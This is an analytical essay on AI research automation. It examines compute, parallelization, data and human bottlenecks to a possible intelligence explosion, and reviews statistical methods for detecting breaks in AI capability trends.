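The condition for self-sustaining acceleration treats research effort as a single number that better AI can keep raising. But research also requires chips for experiments, time for training runs, data, and people to do what AI can't yet do, and a shortage of any of these could limit that effort. Companies could also start adding chips more slowly, which would slow the trend whether people or AI do the research.

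### Experiments need chips

Suppose a company's stock of chips stays fixed while AI gives it a hundred times as many researchers. How much faster its research goes depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. With equal weights on chips $K$ and research labor $L$, a standard formula for research effort is

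$$F = \left(\tfrac12 K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac12 L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}},$$

where $\sigma$ is now the elasticity of substitution between chips and labor. At $\sigma = 1$ the formula becomes $\sqrt{KL}$. The table gives research effort, relative to the starting level, when only the number of researchers grows.

| Researchers | σ = 0.5 (complements) | σ = 1 | σ = 2 (substitutes) |
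|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 times | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

If chips and labor are complements, as in the left-hand column, effort can at most double. Better algorithms let the company run more AI researchers, but those researchers then have to wait for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that a software-only explosion is possible in this case only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. They find this implausible because, if it were true, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion. If chips and labor are substitutes, the usual condition applies, which is that the return to research must exceed one.

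Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ from how AI companies responded as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. The more a company responds by giving each researcher extra compute, the more easily compute seems to substitute for researchers. From 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, they estimated $\sigma$ at 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

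But the models that researchers want to improve keep getting bigger, so a realistic experiment needs more compute each year. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the scale of the leading models instead of raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments produces no extra progress.

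So the same 27 data points support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an input. The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company spent a third as much on it as on training every year. This weakens the −0.10 estimate most, because the number of near-frontier experiments is research compute divided by training compute, which the assumption makes constant across all companies and years. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". The idea behind it is sensible, but it deserves very little weight as a measurement.

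How much a shortage of chips matters depends largely on how well small experiments predict large ones. If researchers can trust runs at a thousandth of full scale, they can do a thousand of them on the chips needed for one full-scale experiment. AI systems that kept getting better at such predictions would get more and more useful results from the same chips, so the shortage would matter less.

Fortune (2026) reported that experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached their highest level on record in mid-August 2026. As The Rundown AI points out, the company's compute also grew, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from AI agents.

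In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more chips. In one model he uses, software progress is proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Doubling labor alone then speeds up progress by 46%, while doubling both inputs doubles it. After accounting for the extra chips, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. If that is right, the speed of the feedback loop depends partly on how quickly Anthropic can get chips.

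### How many researchers can work at once

Jones's equation puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. At $\lambda = 0.5$, four times as many researchers always double the pace, so a million times as many increase it a thousandfold. Trammell (2026) thinks this is implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of new engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

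Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, adds a ceiling to the model. Research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for dividing up their work and combining the results. If today's technology could absorb only a hundred times as many researchers, a millionfold increase in researchers would speed up progress tenfold instead of a thousandfold.

The ceiling can rise with technology such as Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project. If it rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual condition for acceleration still holds. If it rises somewhat more slowly, progress still explodes, but later. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may produce faster exponential growth without an explosion.

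AI researchers have some advantages in working together. New copies can start with everything the old ones know, without years of training, and they can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in the number that can work together. But copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

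Nobody has measured how many agents can work on a problem at once before extra agents only duplicate work. Trammell proposes testing this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, for a fixed time. METR's own NanoGPT runs can't be used to measure this limit, because agents that keep working on one problem also run out of easy improvements.

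*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) reviews the existing experiments and concludes that more agents mainly solve problems faster. On harder problems, the gains from adding agents often shrink very quickly and may stop. An apparent counterexample is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which many people credit to a huge swarm of agents. That success may not carry over to AI research, because mathematics suits swarms unusually well. A computer can check a proof, so agents can safely build on each other's partial results, whereas the result of a small training experiment may not hold up in a larger one.

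### The time a training run takes

Extra chips let a company run more experiments in parallel, but each run includes computations that have to wait for earlier ones. This sets a minimum generation time, and Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that such a minimum rules out infinite capability.

The time needed to train new models is a good reason to distrust forecasts that capability will become infinite at a finite date, but it gives little reason to expect modest growth. In the equation for Yudkowsky's chips, capability grows at a rate proportional to its own square. If the units are chosen so that this smooth curve reaches infinity after six months, but improvements arrive only with a new model every six months, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 over two years. It has only doubled when the smooth curve reaches infinity, but over the next eighteen months it grows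 by another factor of about 900.

Some feedback loops are also much shorter than a full training run. Ord lists fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model, and changes to the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. An AI company can repeat these loops far more often than it can train a new model, though each probably offers less room for improvement.

### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

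Forecasters usually assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used roughly this assumption to estimate that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the sources of this gain.

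Researchers replaced components of a small modern language model with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to perform equally well. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from an older network design called the LSTM to the Transformer that nearly all language models now use, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate reductions gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements overlap.

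Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. They extrapolated an advantage of about 77-fold at the compute budgets of 2017 and several hundredfold at those of 2023. A later change in how developers divide compute between model size and training data also helped mostly at large scale. These two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. At very small budgets, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

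Most of the progress that seems to come from a steady stream of new ideas may therefore come from a couple of old ones, which helped more each year as training runs grew. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would not get that kind of progress. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction implies that efficiency grew 2.1-fold a year, not threefold. In Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, the slower growth would lower the return to research from 1 to about 0.7 and raise the extra effort needed per ECI point from 15% to 23%. Even the 2.1-fold figure includes gains that needed growing compute.

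Scale dependence also makes small experiments less reliable. A method that looks mediocre or even harmful in a small run might prove as important as the Transformer at larger scale, and the company would have to pay for an expensive run to find out.

The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), so the 2023 figures depend on a very long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues' analysis also stops at 2023, before reinforcement learning became so important. And the 2024 estimate, which tested for this kind of scale dependence in data on many published models, found little of it.

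Scale dependence could also help the loop. A leading company already trains at enormous scale, so another discovery like the Transformer could help it a great deal even if it never bought another chip. Ho and colleagues similarly argue that if progress depends on scale, better algorithms may add much more capability at a fixed budget when that budget is large. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that discoveries like the Transformer are rare, which would make progress on fixed chips uneven as well as slower on average.

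### Data and the work left to people

AI progress also depends on training data. In *State of play of AI progress*, an April 2025 essay on Interconnects, Nathan Lambert argues that research on data underlies most algorithmic progress. He describes a set of synthetic examples that his team made to teach a model to follow instructions, which unexpectedly improved its mathematics as well. He calls this a lucky find and doubts that an AI system optimizing a narrow score would make such discoveries.

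AI can produce its own training data when a computer can check the answers, and a commenter on one of Lambert's later essays points out that the supply of mathematical problems is nearly infinite. Research judgment is harder to practice this way. A commenter on the 2025 essay suggests training models to predict the results of training runs and rewarding them for ideas that improve performance in small tests. That might work, but if Gundlach and colleagues are right, relying on small tests would sometimes mean rewarding the wrong ideas.

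The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck even if AI can do every research task. He argues that people can hand work to AI once they understand it well enough to specify it as a task, but they keep the work between tasks, which is hard to specify and still essential. He cites software engineering as a precedent. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much their users have gained.

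OpenAI's figures give this view some support. According to The Rundown AI, people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. However, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that hard-to-automate tasks need not stop the loop if automation advances quickly enough. In Tadepalli's model, automation advancing that quickly would keep raising the ceiling on research.

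The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects people's share of AI research to shrink fast. In a passage quoted in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), he compares the field to mathematics, where AI went from unreliable arithmetic to solving famous problems in about three years. Both fields reward persistence and connections between distant ideas, and in both, Patel says, AI can practice thousands of times on problems with checkable answers. The comparison works well for much of the engineering but is weaker for choosing what to try at full scale, because checking one such choice can take a very expensive training run.

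### Temporary spurts

Even a real acceleration may not last. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 50 spent writing code, 30 waiting for experiments and 20 deciding what to do. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 55 days, and research speeds up by 82%. Making the coding another ten times faster saves only 4.5 more days. While the coding tools were improving, a chart of output would bend upward, as it would at the start of a runaway acceleration, but it would then return to roughly its old slope at a higher level.

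Several spurts in a row can look like a single fast trend. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), Lambert lists three such spurts for language models: much larger models in 2023, models that reason at length by 2025, and AI-assisted polishing of the whole development process in 2026. He writes that "the bottom of every sigmoid feels like an exponential", where a sigmoid is an S-shaped curve.

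The expansion of reinforcement learning could have been such a spurt for time horizons. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that two years of doubling every 3.5 months, instead of every seven, would make horizons about ten times longer and put AI two years ahead of the old schedule. If the old pace then returned, every later milestone would still arrive two years early. If the fast pace continued, the lead would keep growing.

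The post notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. This is good evidence that the speed-up wasn't specific to METR's tasks. But reinforcement learning would raise both measures, so their agreement doesn't show whether the speed-up will last. The slowdown that the post predicted could still happen in 2027.

A temporary source of acceleration can also end unnoticed if another replaces it, so a smooth curve could hide a change in causes that matters to a forecaster. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarizes METR's tentative view that factors other than AI assistance probably contributed more to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, while AI assistance accounts for most of the acceleration now.

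### If compute grows more slowly

Growth may slow partly because of cost. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that continuing to scale up chips at the current rate after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do to METR's trend. They assume that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that efficiency improves according to Jones's equation with experimental compute as the only input. Writing $g$ for a yearly growth rate, the two assumptions give

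$$g_{\text{horizon}} = \theta\,(g_{\text{training}} + g_{\text{efficiency}}), \qquad g_{\text{efficiency}} = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_{\text{experiments}},$$

where $\theta$ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. If training and experimental compute both grow at the rate $g$, then

$$g_{\text{horizon}} = \theta\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g.$$

The factors multiplying $g$ are constant, so if compute grows half as fast, horizons take twice as long to double. Compute counts twice in this model because companies use it both to train models and to discover better algorithms.

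To check whether $\theta$ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models use the same algorithms but very different amounts of compute. If $\theta$ is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families. The results roughly fit this pattern ($R^2 = 0.91$), with some leveling off at the top. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this decisive because it comes from only two families.

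If compute growth slows from about 2028, as OpenAI's own spending projections imply, the forecast date for a 50% horizon of one work month moves from 2029 to 2033. The date for an 80% horizon of the same length moves back seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress needed to reach them comes after the slowdown begins.

Those dates start from the old seven-month doubling trend, and progress has since been faster. At METR's November pace, the 50% horizon reaches a work month around mid-2027, before the projected slowdown begins. The slowdown could still delay later milestones. The growth rates that Genewein and colleagues give for hardware and investment imply that compute was growing about 3.75-fold a year in 2026. If investment stopped growing and only the hardware kept improving, compute would grow 1.5-fold a year. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the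 horizon's doubling time would then lengthen from 3.6 months to nearly twelve, and going from a work month to a work year would take three and a half years instead of thirteen months.

The recent speed-up is also evidence against the model. Horizons began growing about twice as fast in 2024, but according to *METR Time Horizons* compute spending did not, so the link between compute and horizons is looser than the equation implies. More importantly, the model's inputs include neither human nor AI labor, so Whitfill and colleagues rule out a software-only feedback loop by assumption. They say the model applies only until such a loop begins, so the delays it predicts aren't evidence that the loop won't happen.

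### Lambert's case

The two best-known sceptics of 2026 raise most of these obstacles, though neither thinks AI progress is about to stop. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert grants that AI is taking over research engineering and will soon run small experiments and choose settings by itself, but he denies that these gains compound. He argues that each round of self-improvement loses something to friction and that adding agents and compute increases the losses, so progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

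The most convincing source of friction is that AI can optimize only narrow measures. An agent can lower a model's error on a test set, but users often don't find the resulting model more useful. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is getting the last 1–3% of performance without damaging something else. The best researchers balance many measures at once. Lambert remembers that people also expected great things of AutoML, software that searched automatically for better network designs, but that it never changed his job as a doctoral student.

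He also doubts that anyone can use thousands of agents well. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four, and some people can use thirty or forty, but few could think of 300 tasks a day. OpenAI's spending figures fit this fairly well. According to Fortune, the median researcher there used over $600 of computing a day on agents in August 2026, while those at the 90th percentile used over $7,000. This might mean that most people can't direct many agents, or only that most haven't learned to yet. The limit would matter less if agents could assign work to other agents, though Lambert expects them to have the same problem.

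Lambert's expectations about the pace of progress have held up less well than his description of the frictions. In April 2025 he wrote that AI's progress would "not be an obvious acceleration". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the pace there had doubled, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. A lossy loop could also easily produce a doubling, so Lambert's main claim, that there will be no fast takeoff, remains untested.

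### Naam's case

Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that even AI systems that did all the research and coding without people would face diminishing returns at every step. Naam estimates from current data that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That corresponds to a value of about 0.1 to 0.2 for Cunningham and colleagues' three-factor product, well below the 0.56 that their own rough figures give.

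Naam's most striking evidence comes from OpenAI, where the number of tokens (the units of text that models process) per researcher grew 124-fold while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. A 1% increase in AI use thus came with about a 0.1% increase in experiments, which suggests that token counts are a poor measure of research. But the number of experiments probably understates what the AI contributed. If chips limit how many experiments researchers can run, better AI would mainly improve the quality of the experiments, which a count doesn't measure.

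Naam also argues that AI may be needed just to keep progress at its old pace, and cites Anthropic's statement that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining that pace. This matches the chip example in which the researchers' extra speed only offset the extra work. Naam's argument is the best explanation of how AI could do so much research without changing the rate of progress.

But this argument depends on the trend not having accelerated, and in September Naam saw no sign that it had. Less than six weeks later, METR's report described an acceleration that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain. So at Anthropic, AI seems to have done more than offset rising difficulty, at least on well-defined tasks. Naam had warned that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing so too.

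This weakens the case for diminishing returns less than it weakens the claim about the pace. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose November analysis Smith summarizes, accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it costs more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Jones's equation already allows for ideas getting harder to find, so the rising cost makes runaway progress less likely but doesn't rule it out. A forecaster would still need to know how much of the extra spending AI could replace.

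## Statistical methods for trends that may change

The trend in AI progress could steepen because of feedback or flatten because of a shortage of chips. Either change would be a structural break, a point where one trend replaces another. Economists have tested for structural breaks since about 1960, because recessions and policy changes often ruin their forecasts, and AI forecasters have begun to borrow their methods. These methods work best on a long series with a break in the middle, but forecasters of AI research automation have a short series, and the break that matters most is either at the very end of it or still in the future.

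### Testing a date chosen in advance

The simplest test comes from a 1960 paper by the economist Gregory Chow. The forecaster picks a date on which the trend may have changed, fits one straight line to all the data, then fits the data again, allowing a different line after that date. In the manual for the statistics program Stata, the second fit is a regression with extra terms that apply only from the chosen date.

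The second fit never has larger errors, because it has more freedom. If $S_1$ is the sum of squared errors around the single line and $S_2$ the sum around the broken one, the test statistic is

$$F = \frac{(S_1 - S_2)/k}{S_2/(n-m)},$$

where $n$ is the number of data points, $m$ the number of parameters in the broken-line model, and $k$ the number of those that the break added. $F$ compares the improvement per added parameter with the scatter that remains. If it is larger than noise alone would produce in, say, 95% of cases, the forecaster concludes that the trend changed.

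When testing whether a trend changed on a particular date, a forecaster has to choose the date without looking at the trend data. For example, a forecaster could fairly test whether progress changed when a company began using AI agents in its research. Choosing the date because the chart bends there makes the test far too easy to pass, since that date was picked for showing the most apparent change.

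The basic version also assumes equal noise before and after the break, which is wrong for AI scores. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is more than nine points wide, compared with less than four for GPT-5 Pro.

### Searching for the date

If the date of the break is unknown, the forecaster can compute $F$ for every possible date and keep the largest value. Testing more dates makes it more likely that noise alone will produce a large $F$, so the largest value must exceed a higher threshold than an $F$ computed for a single known date. The econometrician Donald Andrews calculated these higher thresholds in 1993.

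*Structural Breaks*, a set of lectures by the econometrician Bruce Hansen (2012), gives a threshold of 12.16 for testing whether one parameter changed at an unknown date. Noise alone pushes the test statistic above that threshold only 1% of the time. If the date is fixed in advance, the threshold is about 6.6. Measured in standard errors (the typical error of an estimate), the thresholds are about 3.5 for an unknown date and 2.6 for a fixed one.

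Even the higher cutoff is too low for short series. Hansen tested for a break in an equation that forecasts American GDP, using about 200 quarterly figures. The test statistic was 27, just above the 1% cutoff of 26.72. But when Hansen simulated the same equation without a break, the statistic was that large 10.6% of the time.

*Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (Bai and Perron, 1998) extended the search to several breaks. The forecaster supplies the series and the shortest stretch that can count as a regime, a period with a single trend. The method estimates the number of breaks, their dates with confidence intervals, and the slope of each regime. It compares ways to divide the series, keeps the division that leaves the smallest squared errors, and adds another break only if the improvement passes a test. A forecaster who needs only the latest regime can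 test the whole series, split it at the break, test the later part, and repeat until no further break appears.

The date of a change can be very uncertain when the change is small. For the GDP equation, the best estimate is the end of 1980. One standard method gives a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982. Another, designed for small breaks, gives 1981 to 2011, which excludes the best estimate.

For AI, the biggest weakness of searching for a break in the trend is that the search can't find a very recent one, however large. A line through the last two or three points can have almost any slope, so Hansen recommends not searching for breaks in the first and last 15% of the data.

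Andrews later designed a test for a change at the end of a series, which compares the errors of the newest points with the errors in every earlier stretch of the same length. With ten old releases and three new ones, there are only eight earlier stretches of three, so the newest stretch would fit worst by luck about one time in nine.

### Epoch AI's two-slope fit

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes a search of this kind on the ECI. From 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, Epoch's researchers kept the 17 that set a record. They wanted a line that bends without jumping, which the usual Bai–Perron procedure can't fit, according to the software company Estima. So they fitted two segments that had to meet, tried 5,000 meeting dates, and chose the date with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The index rose 8.3 points a year before that date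 and 15.5 points a year after it, or 1.85 times as fast.

Across resamples of the data, 90% of the break dates fell between March 2023 and August 2024, and 90% of the speed-ups fell between 1.3 and 3.1. The fit is therefore much better evidence that progress sped up than of when it did or by how much.

The evidence that the trend sped up is decent, but weaker than a chart of the bent and straight lines suggests. Epoch compared the two lines using AIC and BIC, scores that reward a close fit and penalize extra parameters. Both favored the bend, and the difference in BIC corresponds to odds of about 5.7 to 1. The published scores imply that the bend removes about 42% of the squared error, which gives an $F$ of roughly 10. If Epoch had fixed the date of the bend in advance, that would pass the 1% cutoff for 17 points, which is about 8.9. Because Epoch searched for the date, the relevant cutoff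 is closer to Hansen's 12.16, which the result does not reach.

The analysis also left out smooth curves. Epoch AI says elsewhere that a real acceleration might be gradual, and a two-segment fit gives a break date even when the slope has drifted slowly throughout. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) addressed this by comparing eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola. Researchers fitted each curve to the early data, recorded its errors in predicting later releases, then added one more data point and repeated the process. This is a better test than closeness of fit because forecasters also have to predict later data from earlier data.

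Three of the four measures had sped up: the ECI, METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The fourth, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before the change. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted about as well as two straight lines, so Epoch did not settle on a growth rate.

A break date also doesn't identify a cause. The obvious candidate is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024, five months after the fitted break. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* describes the same puzzle for time horizons, where the faster trend seems to start in February or March 2024 and includes several non-reasoning models.

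The estimated bend may come early partly because the two segments have to meet. In its newest fit, with data to 1 September 2026, Epoch drew separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Record-setting reasoning models gained 14 points a year, and the others gained 6. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, their line was 4.7 points above the other. Extended backward, the two lines cross in early February 2024. If growth jumped in September and was faster afterward, a fit that doesn't allow for jumps would therefore place the bend several months before the jump.

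Researchers choose and build benchmarks partly in response to what current models can do. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that this could also explain the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and the time horizon. If so, the two measures do not independently confirm that progress accelerated.

### How soon a break shows

Suppose a score rises 14 points a year, each release scatters around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a new release comes every two months. Then the true pace doubles to 28. A line fitted to the $m$ releases since the break has a slope with standard error

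$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\Delta\sqrt{m(m^2-1)/12}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise (2 points) and $\Delta$ is the gap between releases (one sixth of a year). After three releases the standard error is 8.5 points a year, so the new slope is only about 1.6 standard errors from the old one. After four it is about 2.6.

| Releases since the break | Months since the break | New releases alone | Assuming no jump |
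|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 10 | 3.7 | 4.9 |

The third column is for a known old slope and a break date fixed in advance. In that case, the fourth release is just enough to detect a change at the 1% level. A forecaster who has to search for the break date needs about 3.5 standard errors, and therefore must wait for the fifth release.

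The last column shows the results if the forecaster assumes that the score didn't jump when the pace changed. The old trend, fitted here to two years of releases, then determines where the new trend starts, so the forecaster needs about one fewer release. But if the score did jump, the forecaster can mistake a one-off jump for a faster pace, and reasoning models seem to have brought both a jump and a faster pace.

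Ho and colleagues detected acceleration faster in simulations, usually within two or three months of a doubling of the pace. Their simulated data were much richer, for example 600 models over ten years, or five a month. They also used a looser rule, counting a detection whenever the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a set factor. In simulations with no acceleration, this rule produced false alarms 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed.

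An alarm like that is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has just doubled in speed, an alarm would raise that chance only to about 23%, even if the method never missed a real doubling. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag cases for investigation, which seems right. On the real scores, they found a 1.95-fold speed-up in April 2024, just under their twofold threshold.

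A forecaster can also check whether new models fall outside the range that the old trend predicts. Epoch publishes such a range for the next record-setting model, and for 3 December 2026 it runs from 165.2 to 175.0. The last record in the data was on 9 June. If the pace had doubled that day, the expected score nearly six months later, on 3 December, would be 175.7, just above the range.

### Regimes that come and go

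In 1989 the economist James Hamilton published a model for time series that switch between regimes, and applied it to American output. The forecaster supplies the series and the number of regimes. Each regime has its own growth rate and a fixed chance of switching to another in each period. Fitting the model gives estimates of the growth rates and switching probabilities, and the probability that the economy was in each regime on each date. Hamilton's estimates implied that expansions lasted about ten quarters and recessions about four, and his dates for them closely matched the official ones.

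A probability is often more useful than a verdict of "break" or "no break", and the forecaster can update it with each release. In the example above, suppose the forecaster gives the fast, 28-point regime a 5% chance, and the next release gains 5 points in two months. The expected gain is 2.3 points in the slow regime and 4.7 in the fast one. With noise of 2 points in each score, a 5-point gain is only about 1.5 times as likely in the fast regime, so the 5% rises to 7.5%.

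Hamilton's model worked because the data included several recessions, enough to estimate what a recession looks like, how often one starts and how long it lasts. No AI company has been through a period of fully automated research, so there are no data for estimating the growth rate in that regime or the chance of entering it. A forecaster could guess both, but the resulting probabilities would depend on the guesses. In the model, the old regime also normally returns, which is reasonable for recessions and much less so for automation.

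### Forecasting once the trend has changed

After a suspected break, the forecaster has to decide how much old data to keep. According to Hansen, there is "no good theory" of how to do this and the recommendations conflict. Hansen singles out a 2007 paper by Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann, who showed that the best window for fitting includes all the data since the break and some from before it. The older points pull the estimate toward the old slope but also reduce the noise.

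In the running example, the pace doubled to 28 points a year on the date of the last release that followed the old trend, and four releases have come out since.

| Releases in the fit | Average estimate of the slope | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 new | 28 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 4 new, 1 old | 28 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 4 new, 2 old | 26 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 4 new, 3 old | 24 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
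| 4 new, 12 old | 17 | 0.7 | 11.3 |

The last row, which fits all the data, has by far the smallest standard error, so a forecaster who used it would report a narrow range around a badly wrong slope. METR's doubling times for trends starting in 2019, 2023 and 2024 also differ because of the choice of window.

Finding the best row requires knowing the date and size of the break. Averaging the forecasts from several windows avoids having to choose one. Averaging all five rows gives a slope of about 24.5, which is worse than the best window but much better than the longest. Hansen recommends the simpler approach of finding the break date and fitting only the data after it, since Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations suggest that more complicated rules gain little. That is sensible with 200 quarterly figures, but with four releases, the table suggests keeping a couple of old ones.

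Two other methods, which the economists Michael Clements and David Hendry studied in detail, don't require knowing when the trend changed. Intercept correction adds the latest forecast error to the next forecast, which shifts the old line up or down to meet the newest data. Differencing drops the old line and predicts that the next change will equal the latest one.

Six months after the break in the example, the score has risen 14 points, while the old trend predicted 7. The old trend predicts a rise of 14 points after a year, but the score will have risen 28. Intercept correction adds the 7-point error to the old trend's prediction, which gives 21. Differencing adds a second 14-point gain to the first and predicts 28, which is right on average.

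These methods add noise. The differenced forecast depends on just two scores, each with noise of 2 points, so their combined error has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. If the trend hasn't changed, the added noise brings no benefit, so these methods are most useful to a forecaster who already has reason to suspect a break.

None of these methods can predict a break, because their only inputs are past scores. Suppose a score has been rising 7 points every six months and the pace is about to double. The day before it does, the latest forecast error still averages zero and the latest six-month gain is still 7 points. Short windows, averaged windows, intercept correction and differencing therefore all predict a gain of 14 points for the coming year, which is 14 points too low. In a milder, real case from Ho and colleagues, a straight line fitted at the start of September 2024, days before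 the first reasoning models, slightly underestimated the following year. Predicting the change would have required knowledge of what drives the trend, as the Lucas critique implies.

### Weighting the regimes before a break

A forecaster who expects a possible break can list the regimes that might follow, calculate a date for each, and give each a weight. In the earlier example, the seven doublings from a 16-hour time horizon in April 2026 to one of a work year would take 2.0 years at METR's recent pace and 4.1 years at the older one. If AI research automation doubles the recent pace, they would take 1.0 year.

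| Weights on 1.0, 2.0 and 4.1 years | Average | Median | Chance within 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 60%, 30% | 2.5 years | 2.0 years | 10% |
| 55%, 35%, 10% | 1.7 years | 1.0 year | 55% |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 3.2 years | 4.1 years | 10% |

The median moves from spring 2027 to spring 2030 even though the data and the doubling times stay the same. The averages are also misleading. The first row averages 2.5 years, but no regime gives that result, and the most likely outcomes are 2.0 and 4.1 years. A forecaster should publish the weights along with the date.

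The break may also come partway through. If the recent pace continues for $s$ years and then doubles, the total time is $1 + s/2$ years, for any $s$ up to two. A doubling after one year gives 1.5 years. Allowing for uncertainty about when the break comes spreads the forecast over the dates between the first two, but the forecaster must then choose another set of weights.

The time-horizon series can't supply the weights. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies the weight $w_i$ on each regime by the likelihood $L_i$, the probability of the observed data if that regime is the true one, and rescales the results to add up to one:

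$$w_i' = \frac{w_i L_i}{\sum_j w_j L_j}.$$

If the break is still in the future, all three regimes imply the same past, so the existing data are equally likely under each. Updating on those data leaves the weights unchanged, however many past models METR has tested.

Data can inform the forecast once the break has happened. In the earlier example of a score that rises either 14 or 28 points a year, the estimated slope since the break might be exactly 28. A forecaster who initially gave the faster pace a 10% probability would then give it about 30% after three releases and 77% after four. One who started at 50% would be at 80% and then 97%. The two would nearly agree within a year, but by then the faster pace could have covered most of the seven doublings.

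Until then, the weights must come from other sources, which could include the history of other trends and estimates of how strongly AI feeds back into research.

### How often trends have broken before

World economic growth provides precedents for large changes in trend. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Robin Hanson (1998) fitted two million years of estimated world output with three regimes. Output doubles every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry once that regime fully takes over. Each new regime was more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If the next jump is of similar size, the economy would double about every one to two weeks. Hanson writes more cautiously in the abstract of another version that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a regime might appear within a century.

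The base rate of regime changes depends on whether one counts by years or by doublings of output. Two changes in two million years is one in a million per year. But Hanson's forecasts assume that a regime lasts for a certain amount of growth, and the three regimes together cover about 26 doublings of output. Two changes in 26 doublings, at the recent rate of one doubling every 15 years, is about 0.5% a year, which is 5,000 times the first figure.

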